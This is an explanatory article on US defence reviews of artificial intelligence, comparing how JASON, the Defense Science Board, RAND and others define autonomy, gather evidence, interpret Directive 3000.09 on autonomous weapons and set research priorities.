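# Defence Reviews of Artificial Intelligence: Research Priorities and Timelines for Autonomy

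## Who writes defence reviews of AI and what evidence they use

A defence review of artificial intelligence (AI) is a study or strategy, written by or for a defence ministry or legislature, that assesses what AI can do for the armed forces and recommends what to do about it. Most reviews cover some mix of which research to fund, how far machines may act without human direction, and how soon usable systems will arrive. The US examples concern the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025 and referred to here as "the Pentagon".

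These reviews come from groups with very different ties to the US Department of Defense. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) comes from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government through a program office at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies. The Defense Science Board is closer to the department. It is a standing federal committee that advises the Secretary of Defense and forms a new panel for each subject. Two of these panels wrote *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016).

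Congress also orders reviews, usually through the annual defence authorization act. Section 238(e) of the act for fiscal year 2019 required a study of AI, which the Pentagon assigned to the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) assessed how well placed the department was to build, buy, test and use AI. Section 1051 of the same act created the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body described in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record as an independent entity within the executive branch. The commission published its final report in 2021.

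Other documents come from the Pentagon's leaders and from Congress. The leaders set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a January 2026 memo, and in 2025 Congress passed legislation for a steering committee on advanced AI. Funding agencies also write their own plans. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, issued a research roadmap for university scientists in its AI Forge program.

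### The basic terms

The reviews do not share a definition of AI. JASON loosely defined it as intelligence exhibited by machines, but its working definition was the research done by computer scientists who identify with certain sub-fields, including computer vision, language processing, robotics and planning. In 2016 the Defense Science Board defined AI as computer systems performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as perception, conversation and decision-making. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) at RAND declined to choose a definition. In their short summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, they counted as many as five in the 2019 defence act and found no agreement on a common one in dozens of interviews.

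Machine learning is the part of AI in which programmers write an algorithm that builds its own statistical model from a large set of examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task themselves. The algorithm then applies the model to cases outside that set. JASON illustrated the difference with target recognition. Engineers once built and measured a careful model of each target and coded the results by hand. With machine learning, they collect many pictures of targets and non-targets, and the algorithm finds the boundary between the two. When a new target appears, they retrain the model.

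Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each unit, or neuron, in such a network takes inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the total through a function $f$:

$$a = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The function must not be a straight line, because any stack of layers would then reduce to a single linear step. A common choice is $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. To train the network, engineers give it an input whose correct output $y$ they know, measure the error, for instance $E = \frac{1}{2}(y-a)^2$, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it: $\delta w = -\eta\, \partial E / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Back-propagation computes those derivatives one layer at a time, working backwards from the output.

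Deep learning is much older than the boom. In the 1960s nobody knew how to train deep networks efficiently, because changing one number in the middle of a network could have unpredictable effects on the output, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. JASON recounted that researchers had the main pieces by the 1980s but lacked large labelled data sets and fast enough hardware. Graphics processors supplied the hardware, and deep networks spread through image processing after one called AlexNet won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012.

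Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary between sources, and sometimes within a single source. JASON described AGI as a research area that seeks machines able to perform any task a human might do, and took one version of that wording from Wikipedia. Elsewhere in the same report, JASON added the capacity to sustain long-term goals and intent. This is a separate property, since a machine could in principle do every intellectual task on request and have no lasting aims. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), written for legislators, uses a lower threshold of human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks rather than all of them.

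The Pentagon numbers its research spending by how close the work is to a usable product. Category 6.1 is basic research, which Tarraf and colleagues described as work not aligned with a particular product or application. Category 6.2 is applied research and 6.3 is advanced technology development. After that come prototypes (6.4), the development of systems meant for production (6.5), management and test support (6.6) and upgrades to systems already in service (6.7). A panel confined to 6.1 therefore reviews basic research but no prototypes or working systems. A "program of record" is an approved acquisition program with its own funding.

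### Who asks, and what they ask

A review starts with a sponsor, whose wording of the task determines much of what follows. JASON's sponsor was the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The statement of work began with the problem that intelligent robots did reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to armed forces. The sponsor proposed developing a science base for AGI to address this, and asked four yes/no questions: Had the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way already happened? Was there enough progress on reasoning and planning in large, partly known domains? Did neuroscientists understand social cognition well enough for engineers to build machines that users would trust and that could represent users' goals? Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what people wanted?

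The sponsor's four questions all concern the state of the science in 2016. The sponsor did not ask JASON how fast the science was moving or what would follow if that pace held. JASON's answers, which were mostly no, therefore describe the science in that year and are not a forecast.

The Defense Science Board was asked instead how to expand the use of autonomy. In terms of reference dated 29 March 2010, the Under Secretary of Defense for acquisition cited dramatic technical progress and requested a roadmap for realizing the battlefield potential of autonomous systems as rapidly and efficiently as possible, but also asked the panel to look for new vulnerabilities. In November 2014 the board was asked what problems stood in the way of greater operational use of autonomy. In both cases the sponsor had already decided that more autonomy was desirable, so the panels concentrated on obstacles.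 Their reports are therefore useful for identifying what was slowing the Pentagon's adoption of autonomy, but they are weaker evidence on whether the systems would be worth having.

In December 2018, the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, asked RAND for an independent assessment in the spirit of the law Congress had written. The researchers consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the text and reduced it to three objectives: assess the state of AI relevant to the Pentagon, assess the department's readiness, and recommend changes. Tarraf and colleagues left out which technologies the Pentagon should pursue and how it compared with other countries, because both questions were outside their mandate. The Center had an interest in one of the study's main findings, that the Pentagon had given it too little authority and money. However,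 RAND also criticized the department's AI strategy in the same report for lacking baselines and measures of progress.

### Who briefs the panel and what it may see

JASON heard 17 briefings over three days, 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine came from university researchers, seven from government officials and one from industry, given by Peter Norvig of Google. David Han, an official in the sponsoring office, arranged them. All were unclassified and dealt with basic research, and the panel heard nothing about development projects or programs of record.

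For examples of weapons with some autonomy, the scientists' footnotes cite a manufacturer's website for an unmanned carrier aircraft, a newspaper story and a DARPA web page for a submarine-hunting vessel, and Wikipedia for a South Korean sentry robot. This hardly matters for a study of basic science, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the report on how advanced military AI was at the time, because the scientists had seen no more of it than a diligent member of the public.

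The shortage of company witnesses is harder to excuse. Only one of JASON's 17 briefers came from a company, yet JASON itself found that cutting-edge AI research increasingly required large organizations with large labelled data sets and banks of graphics processors. Such organizations were mostly companies. In early 2019 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, drawing on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey, put AI research and development spending at about $30 billion a year and named six dominant firms: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and IBM. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending was $927 million in fiscal 2020, up from just over $600 million in 2016. The two sums do not measure quite the same thing, and the second leaves out classified work, but the gap of roughly thirty to one is so wide that it would remain large even if both figures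 were imprecise.

The Defense Science Board had access to evidence from inside the Department of Defense. Its 2012 panel took 24 briefings: 16 from the armed services and other parts of government, six from defence contractors, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, one from a trade association for unmanned vehicles and one from a private consultant. No university researcher or internet company briefed the panel, although five of its members were professors. In 2015 the next panel heard 25 people, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense, several DARPA managers, the Pentagon's head of operational testing and an IBM executive. Again, none came from a civilian university. The briefings covered systems in service as well as research, commercial work and activity abroad.

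That second panel also included people from Google, Amazon and IBM, who may have influenced its conclusions. The Defense Science Board used Amazon as its worked example of a business built with autonomy, and described commercial markets as driving the technology. Program managers and contractors know why a drone is late or why its operators distrust it, but they are less likely to know what a research laboratory will publish next year.

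RAND used interviews instead of briefings. Tarraf and colleagues conducted 102: 59 inside the Pentagon, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine with academics. They added six historical case studies and a quantitative review of the Pentagon's AI investments. Of the four studies, this one has the broadest evidence and is the only one with substantial input from companies. But the investment review is in a non-public annex, so outsiders cannot check whether spending matched what the interviewees described.

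The reviews also drew on some of the same people. Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research briefed the Defense Science Board's first panel, was a government adviser to its second, and then briefed JASON. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed the board in February 2015 and JASON in June 2016. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory advised the board and briefed JASON. Several members of the board's 2012 panel also returned for its next study. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the panels had heard from different people.

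### When evidence closes

Every panel stops taking evidence some time before it publishes, because the report then has to be drafted and approved. The board's 2016 study also went through a security review, which cleared the text on 1 June that year.

| Review | Commissioned | Evidence gathering ended | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, first study | March 2010 | October 2011 | July 2012 |
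| Defense Science Board, second study | November 2014 | August 2015 | June 2016 |
| JASON | Not stated | July 2016 (last briefing) | January 2017 |
| Tarraf and colleagues at RAND | December 2018 | August 2019 (government interviews) | 2019 |

A delay of nine or ten months between gathering evidence and publishing matters more in AI than in a study of ship hulls, because AI can change in that time or soon afterwards. AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, a year after the first Defense Science Board panel had stopped gathering evidence and a few months after it had published. The second panel held its last briefings in July 2015. In March 2016, before the panel published, Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. JASON noted that people had long thought the board game required something like general intelligence. The panel's staff kept adding published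 facts after the briefings ended (the report cites drone registrations from January 2016), but no witness could tell the members what the match meant.

JASON's January 2017 report covered the AlphaGo match but did not anticipate the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it five months later, in June 2017. Different witnesses in the summer of 2016 probably would not have revealed it, but hearing from more company researchers might have given the panel a better sense of how quickly such advances were arriving.

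RAND was quicker, with about four months at most between its last government interview and publication. Tarraf and colleagues still warned that some Pentagon initiatives might have changed in the meantime. To keep its 2026 roadmap current, DARPA plans to update it every six months while the program runs. Frequent updates suit a list of research problems, but they would be hard to manage for a review based on a hundred interviews or a panel of several dozen senior people.

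### What force the advice has

None of these studies is binding. Both Defense Science Board reports open with a notice that their contents do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position. The board's chairman endorses a report and forwards it to the under secretary who asked for it, and the department then decides what to do. The board addresses its recommendations to named offices, so readers can later check which ones did not act. JASON addressed its recommendations to the Pentagon's senior leadership in general.

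One test of a review's influence is whether later panels find the same fault. The Defense Science Board called for new ways of testing autonomous systems in 2012, and its successors did so again in 2016. In 2019, Tarraf and colleagues judged that testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications were safe and performed as required. The repetition alone doesn't show whether officials ignored the advice or tried to follow it and found the problem too hard.

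Defence reviews reach a wider audience once they are published. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* credits Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, with first reporting JASON's study. His summary focused on the distinction between AI and AGI and on the difficulty of proving AI systems safe. Motherboard's headline presented JASON's assessment of the state of research as reassurance about humanity's future.

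The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a congressional commission, wrote with legislators in mind. *Foundations of Future Defense*, a chapter of its final report, has a companion "Blueprint for Action" that sets out steps for government. Those steps could take effect only if Congress and the Pentagon adopted them. A strategy memo doesn't need to be adopted, because the officials who receive it answer to the person who signed it.

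## What the reviews mean by autonomy

Defence reviews use "autonomy" to describe machines as different as a steam-engine governor and a robot with its own purposes. The definition determines which weapons need special approval, how many of an armed force's existing systems count as autonomous, and what kind of machine is meant in a forecast of when autonomous systems will arrive.

### Following rules or setting goals

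JASON observed in 2017 that people use "autonomy" in two quite different senses. Sometimes they mean the freedom of will or action to set one's own goals, which humans have and an AGI would have. At other times they mean only that a machine applies rules to what its sensors detect, however complex the rules and data. JASON considered this a "much more prosaic" ability, close to what "automatic" means.

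The weapons JASON cited, including an uncrewed carrier aircraft and a sentry robot, all worked by following rules. JASON judged that they were "not even a small step" towards machines that form their own intentions, and that the Pentagon risked confusing the public by calling them "autonomous weapons".

The distinction is a good answer to the fear that existing drones have wills of their own, but it is less useful for comparing weapons. A thermostat and a drone that replans its route around an enemy radar both apply rules to sensor data, although the drone is far harder to build and predict. The "small step" remark is also partly a prediction about research. Engineers who develop weapons that can perceive and plan might produce methods that later help to build more general agents, and a definition can't rule that out.

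Even careful readers mixed up different meanings of autonomy. Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) quoted JASON's distinction at length, but also described "sentient machines" as a distant prospect. JASON's test concerned goals and intent, which a machine might have without feeling anything.

### The Defense Science Board's two definitions

The 2012 Defense Science Board panel defined autonomy broadly, as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic, or "self-governing" within limits that programmers set. Any capability that people delegate to the machine counts. The panel traced the engineering term to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

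The governor no longer qualifies under the definition that the Defense Science Board adopted in 2016. A system that can't deviate from prescriptive rules is automated. An autonomous system must "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and its situation. A drone that flies through a fixed list of waypoints is therefore automated, while a drone instructed only to photograph a bridge is autonomous if it plans its own route and changes it when the weather worsens.

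This distinction is hard to apply. Route-planning software also executes instructions that somebody wrote, so whether it "deviates" depends on the level of detail at which one examines it. The 2016 panel's examples are also broader than its definition. Its list of commercial techniques for autonomous sensing and decision support includes tools that flag fraudulent card payments within 10 milliseconds. Such a tool classifies a payment, and the panel doesn't describe it as composing a course of action.

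The panel also separated autonomy "at rest", which operates in software such as planning programs and expert advisers, from autonomy "in motion", which has a physical presence, as in robots and self-driving vehicles. Amazon had both kinds, in its recommendation engine and its book-packaging line. Counting drones to measure military autonomy would therefore miss the software. It would also overstate the autonomy of the vehicles, since the panel found that the vast majority of the Pentagon's robots and uncrewed vehicles were remotely operated.

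The 2012 panel said that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. The later panel said that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

### Why the 2012 panel rejected "levels of autonomy"

Many military roadmaps of the time graded vehicles by level of autonomy. According to the Defense Science Board, most drew on popular versions of early work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan for NASA. Sheridan had wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment. Planners turned his descriptions into a scale that vehicles were expected to move up.

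The panel's main objection was that a vehicle does many things at once, and people are involved in each to a different degree. A patrol drone might hold its own altitude, follow a route that its operator can redraw, and leave every judgment about the video to an analyst. If the radio link fails, it might fly home by itself. No single level of autonomy describes that drone, and the division of labor between it and people can change during the mission.

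The ladder also shifted money from the computer's cooperation with the operator to the computer itself. Designers added functions to reach the next level, and military units then needed extra people to do whatever the machine could not. The armed services, and even groups within one service, spent time and money reconciling conflicting definitions. The panel suspected that all this added to commanders' fears of machines without limits.

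The task force on autonomy in US Department of Defense (DoD) systems proposed a framework for examining a design in three steps. Designers first ask how the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander each share their tasks with computers. They then ask how that sharing changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission. Finally, they examine five trade-offs. One is between optimality and resilience, because a system tuned to give the best answer in familiar conditions tends to be brittle in unfamiliar ones. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a slide briefing by the panel's co-chairs (Murphy and Shields, 2012), adds that shifting a function from a person to a computer affects performance, cost and staffing.

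This is sound advice for engineers, but it gives forecasters and lawyers no single grade to work with. Under the framework, they can ask when a computer will be able to take over a specific task in a specific phase of a mission, but not when the Navy will reach "level five". The narrower question can be answered with evidence.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, gives officials who approve weapons the yes-or-no test they need. A weapon is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Intelligence, learning and goals are not part of the test.

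A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and home in on its target, as long as a person chooses the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a general class of target is not enough, so a weapon that searches for and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

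The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called this the first major update of the policy. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces the old definition, which referred to a "human operator", whereas the new one refers only to an "operator". The change appears to be stylistic rather than a loosening, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

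Above all, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the text does not require a person to approve each attack. Reviewers look for human judgment both in planning an attack and in using the weapon, so a commander could exercise much of it before launch by setting the area, the time and the kind of target. The weapon must stay within the limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input.

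Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check the scope for human judgment, the risk to people and things that are not targets, the testing, and the legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets triggers a new review.

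Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

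The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent, and pointed out that the policy does not bind the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

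The semi-autonomous category probably matters more than the waiver, because whether a weapon qualifies can depend on how crews use it. A "fire and forget" missile finds its target after launch. The directive classes it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the procedures were careless, the same missile would in effect select its own targets.

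In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions did need an update, because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The same month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval, which does not make the rules law. In November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) still cited the 2023 text as the US definition in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

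How the Pentagon defines autonomy may soon matter more, because the definition could help officials decide which units and programs belong to a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were working to set up the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

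### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes people's role in the "loop" in which a system detects something, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

The Defense Science Board gave air and missile defence as an example. In manual mode, the operator helps to identify and validate a target and then launches an interceptor. In automatic mode, the system detects targets and engages them unless the operator calls it off. Switching from manual to automatic mode moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop" without any change of equipment.

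Elsewhere in that report, the panel used "on the loop" differently. Its diagram shows a person who steps in to permit actions outside the machine's designed limits, so that the machine can exploit an unexpected opportunity. A policy that requires only "a human on the loop" does not specify whether that person can only veto actions, which makes the system more cautious, or can grant exceptions, which lets it do more.

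The loop terms also do not exactly match the categories in Directive 3000.09, because they describe who can still intervene, while the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. For example, an operator who selects a target and fires a homing missile may be unable to recall it. The operator is then out of the loop after launch, but the missile is still semi-autonomous under the directive.

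Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, doubt that close control is the right aim. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about regulation, assumes that people micromanage fairly simple machines. They would have commanders treat capable machines more like subordinates, by stating a purpose and limits and leaving the method open. Many Western forces say they command people this way. The approach also moves most human judgment to before the machine acts, when the commander knows least about the situation it will face.

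### No benchmark for "fully autonomous"

Hepworth and colleagues report that there is no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous. They say autonomy is generally accepted to be a spectrum. Governments can therefore set the threshold for full autonomy where it suits them. China backed a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues describe the criteria it used as technically and logically implausible.

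Britain's defence ministry similarly defined autonomous systems in 2017 as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", then stated that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose this strict definition to make such a statement possible. It has since softened the wording. The old definition would also be harder to apply today, because current AI models can interpret orders in ordinary language and people disagree about whether that amounts to understanding.

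Lundgren and Wood find the opposite fault in the US definition and similar ones, which are so broad that they include missile interceptors, landmines and other weapons that have existed for decades. Read literally, these definitions might also cover combat dogs, or a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that adds the capacity to cause loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

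They propose a broad base definition, to which users add details such as the type of target and the degree of supervision. The base covers machines that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". They also want any definition to be neutral about time, so that nobody can word it to exclude every existing weapon. The scheme would make disputes over which weapons to restrict harder to hide in the wording of a definition, though it would not end them.

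### One mine-hunting vehicle, several answers

Hunting sea mines shows how much the definition of autonomy matters. When the Defense Science Board reported in 2016, the Navy used separate vehicles to find and destroy mines. An uncrewed craft such as the MK 18 Mod 2 searched for them, and people at a command center examined its data. A second mission then destroyed the mines, for instance with Seafox, a wire-guided craft that carries an explosive charge. That mission still took a crewed vessel into the minefield. The panel wanted to find and destroy mines in one trip, with onboard software to recognize them and a remote operator to confirm each one.

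Suppose engineers build two models of a single vehicle that plans its own search of an assigned stretch of water, changes the plan as it learns more, recognizes mines and blows them up. The "Ask-first" model sends an image to an operator and waits for approval before it fires, while the "Fire-alone" model destroys whatever it classifies as a mine.

| Definition of "autonomous" | Ask-first | Fire-alone |
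|---|---|---|
| JASON: sets its own goals | No | No |
| JASON: applies rules to sensor data | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Science Board, 2012: performs delegated functions | Yes, in searching and navigating | Yes |
| Defense Science Board, 2016: composes and selects courses of action | Yes, in planning its search | Yes |
| Department of Defense, 2023: selects and engages targets | No, semi-autonomous | Yes |
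| British defence ministry, 2017: understands higher-level intent | No | No |

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the Navy's unarmed search craft, and it probably does not cover Seafox, because an operator guides Seafox by wire. Ask-first needs no senior review, but Fire-alone does, assuming that its explosive charge makes it a weapon system. Ordering Fire-alone to destroy every mine of a certain model would not change this, since a model is a general class of target. Fire-alone might not need review if an operator supervised it while it cleared a path for uncrewed ships. The directive exempts mines, even though they need no operator to select a target, so a machine that removes mines could face more scrutiny than the mines themselves.

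Whether fire-alone leaves the human on or out of the loop depends on communications. The human is on the loop while the vehicle has a link and its operator has time to react. If the vehicle dives out of contact, the human is out of the loop, even though the vehicle itself hasn't changed. This is common under water. The Defense Science Board noted in 2012 that physical limits on communication there nearly force designers to use more autonomy.

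The Navy's search craft already had autonomy under the 2012 definition when the board wrote about it. The 2016 panel thought a package much like Ask-first could pass to the fleet after a four-year program. Yet a reader who took autonomy to mean setting one's own goals could reasonably have said that an autonomous mine-hunter was decades away. JASON quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who looked as far ahead as 2030 and thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Better sonar would not make such machines arrive sooner. A forecast of "autonomous mine hunting by 2030" can be judged right or wrong only if its author specifies which decisions the vehicle will make alone and whether anyone will be able to stop it.

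## What US reviews say should be researched

Between 2012 and 2021, US reviews of military AI mostly recommended that the Pentagon fund research, above all on how people could trust, test and work with intelligent machines. The Pentagon's own strategy of January 2026 focuses mainly on deploying commercial AI quickly. Part of the difference comes from who wrote the documents and what their sponsors had asked, and the rest from a change in thinking about where useful AI comes from.

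### Getting people and machines to work together

The Defense Science Board's 2012 panel found that the armed forces were neglecting some autonomy that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. Other technology was too immature for an operator to delegate tasks to it with confidence. For that, the panel recommended a research program coordinated across the armed services, with four emphases:

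- natural ways for people to control machines, and collaboration that people can trust
- perception and awareness of what is happening in a complex battle
- large teams of crewed and uncrewed systems
- test and evaluation of autonomous systems

Much of this list stems from staffing needs. Most uncrewed vehicles needed at least two people, one to operate the vehicle and another to watch the incoming data or protect the operator. The panel rejected as a fallacy some planners' hope that one person would soon supervise many aircraft, as an air traffic controller does. A controller can leave an airliner's problems to its pilot, but the supervisor of an uncrewed fleet has to stop monitoring the map and start flying a damaged aircraft in an unknown state. DARPA had shown one operator controlling four vehicles, but only while everything went to plan.

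The panel wanted interfaces that show what a machine is doing and why. It did not expect researchers to develop these unprompted, because they were mostly studying how people interact with assistive and entertainment robots. Swarms of cheap machines that follow simple rules can act together without a radio link, but engineers had no tools to predict whether the desired group behaviour would emerge, or what would happen if the surroundings changed radically.

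These recommendations had some effect. *Autonomous Horizons*, a slide briefing by Zacharias from his time as the Air Force's chief scientist, credits the four emphases with driving the Pentagon's main categories of autonomy research, which match them almost one for one. This is unusually direct evidence of a review's influence, although the categories don't show how much funding the research received.

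Zacharias also showed with a simple calculation why the arrangement of the team matters. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and a machine 85%. If they judge separately and the team succeeds whenever at least one is right, its reliability is

$$1 - (1 - 0.90)(1 - 0.85) = 0.985$$

If the person sees only what the machine passes on, both have to be right:

$$0.90 \times 0.85 = 0.765$$

In the second arrangement, a fairly good machine makes the person perform worse than they would alone. The first result is optimistic because it assumes that the person and the machine make unrelated mistakes and that somebody can tell which is right when they disagree. Still, the gap of 22 percentage points comes entirely from the design of the team.

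The Air Force later turned these concerns into a much longer agenda. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a book-length successor to the slides, Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues (2019) grouped their recommendations under six headings: how autonomous systems should behave, architectures and technologies, challenge problems, development processes, organizational structures, and a shared "knowledge platform". They wanted a common framework because roboticists, psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers had been approaching autonomy separately.

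### Research as preparation for buying

JASON assumed in 2017 that companies would supply much of the AI in future weapons, and it supported basic research partly so that the Pentagon could buy well. The first of its six recommendations was to track and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, with a staff of program officers who understood them. Without such people, JASON thought, the Pentagon could not be a "smart buyer" or meet needs that no company shared. It also advised against relying only on deep learning, because probabilistic models could often learn from much less data.

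The second recommendation was to build a discipline of AI engineering. JASON drew on the computer scientist Mary Shaw's account of how a field develops from a craft, through a commercial stage that still relies on trial and error, into professional engineering. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and wanted the Pentagon to speed up its development, especially on reliability and related properties. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a network of systems-engineering researchers that works for the Pentagon, also called for treating AI as an engineering discipline and certifying it as strictly as other mission-critical technology. This suggests that AI had not become such a discipline in the nine years between the two reports.

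JASON's third recommendation was to keep the AGI portfolio modest and give significant support to human augmentation, meaning AI that makes people better at a task instead of replacing them. JASON did not see AGI advancing quickly, and augmentation was closer to use than AGI. For military trucks, JASON thought some form of driver assistance was more likely than full autonomy.

The fourth and fifth recommendations concerned data and computing hardware. The Pentagon's missions produced data that nobody else had, and JASON urged it to label those data for research and to save operational data wherever possible. JASON also wanted central stocks of data and graphics processors for researchers inside and outside government, because only large organizations could still afford cutting-edge work. The model for these shared resources was MOSIS, a service that lets researchers share the cost of having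 chips made.

The Pentagon would not always need to train a network from scratch. In transfer learning, engineers take a network already trained on public images and retrain only its top few layers on military images.

Finally, JASON recommended a survey of small devices, such as sensors, in which built-in AI might allow a breakthrough. The reasoning was about energy. Each new generation of chips was expected to deliver only about 20% more operations per joule, compared with 180% in earlier decades, so further gains had to come from better design. One method is to remove connections that hardly affect a network's output. In some layers engineers could keep 10% of the connections, and only about 30% of the incoming signals were non-zero at any moment. The remaining work is

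$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03$$

of the original, or about 33 times less. Graphics processors handle such irregular calculations badly, which is the argument for special chips. JASON cited a compressed network of 470 kilobytes that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which took up 240 megabytes. It did not tell the Pentagon to start designing chips, only to consider paying for them if the survey found a good use.

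### Ten projects and five prizes

The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel was more interested in getting autonomy into service. It made 11 recommendations for changing how the Pentagon works, which it considered far more important and urgent than any single program. The recommendations covered software engineering, cyber defence, tests for software that learns, testing throughout a system's life, simulation, early experiments by military units, staff training, scouting for new technology, a senior committee to oversee autonomy, communication with the public, and defence against enemy autonomy.

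Most of these recommendations were meant to build trust. An operator needs to be able to tell when a machine is working outside its competence, and to intervene. The recommendation on enemy autonomy was meant to prepare US defences early. The panel found a drone on the shopping site Alibaba for $400, with satellite navigation, a thermal sensor and room for a one-kilogram payload. It noted that the United States had been slow to protect itself against cyberattacks and electronic warfare, and was now paying heavily to patch its systems.

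To show military units what autonomy could do, the panel proposed ten projects that could start at once:

- combining secret and public data to spot cyberattacks early
- processing surveillance data on board the aircraft
- analysing captured phones and computers within hours or days
- sharing out radio frequencies automatically
- finding and destroying sea mines with uncrewed craft
- responding automatically to cyberattacks
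- laying minefields of uncrewed torpedoes
- giving ground units their own small uncrewed aircraft
- predicting supply needs and adapting plans to them
- moving robotic warehouses quickly to new places

The panel's proposed programs varied greatly in cost. It estimated $10 million over two years for supply planning, but $580 million for its two programs on radio frequencies. It did not propose major new weapons programs, because budgets were tight.

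The surveillance project was meant to prove that an aircraft could select on its own which data were worth sending. Airborne cameras were collecting far more data than radio links could carry, and an enemy could attack the links. For about $80 million over three years, DARPA and Air Force laboratories would install analysis software on an uncrewed aircraft the size of a business jet. The aircraft would transmit only useful findings, over the kind of low-bandwidth link that might survive in a war. The goal was a better than 90% chance that the transmission would include information about a target. The aircraft would then have to find and track surface-to-air missiles in Red Flag, a large air-combat exercise.

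Air Force software on the ground had already detected moving people and vehicles more than 90% of the time. The new difficulty was doing this in the air, with less computing power and a data link too slow to carry everything. The slow link also made the test harder to cheat, because software that flagged every object as a target would never miss one but would overload the link. A separate limit on false alarms would have been better, since even a slow link can carry many of them.

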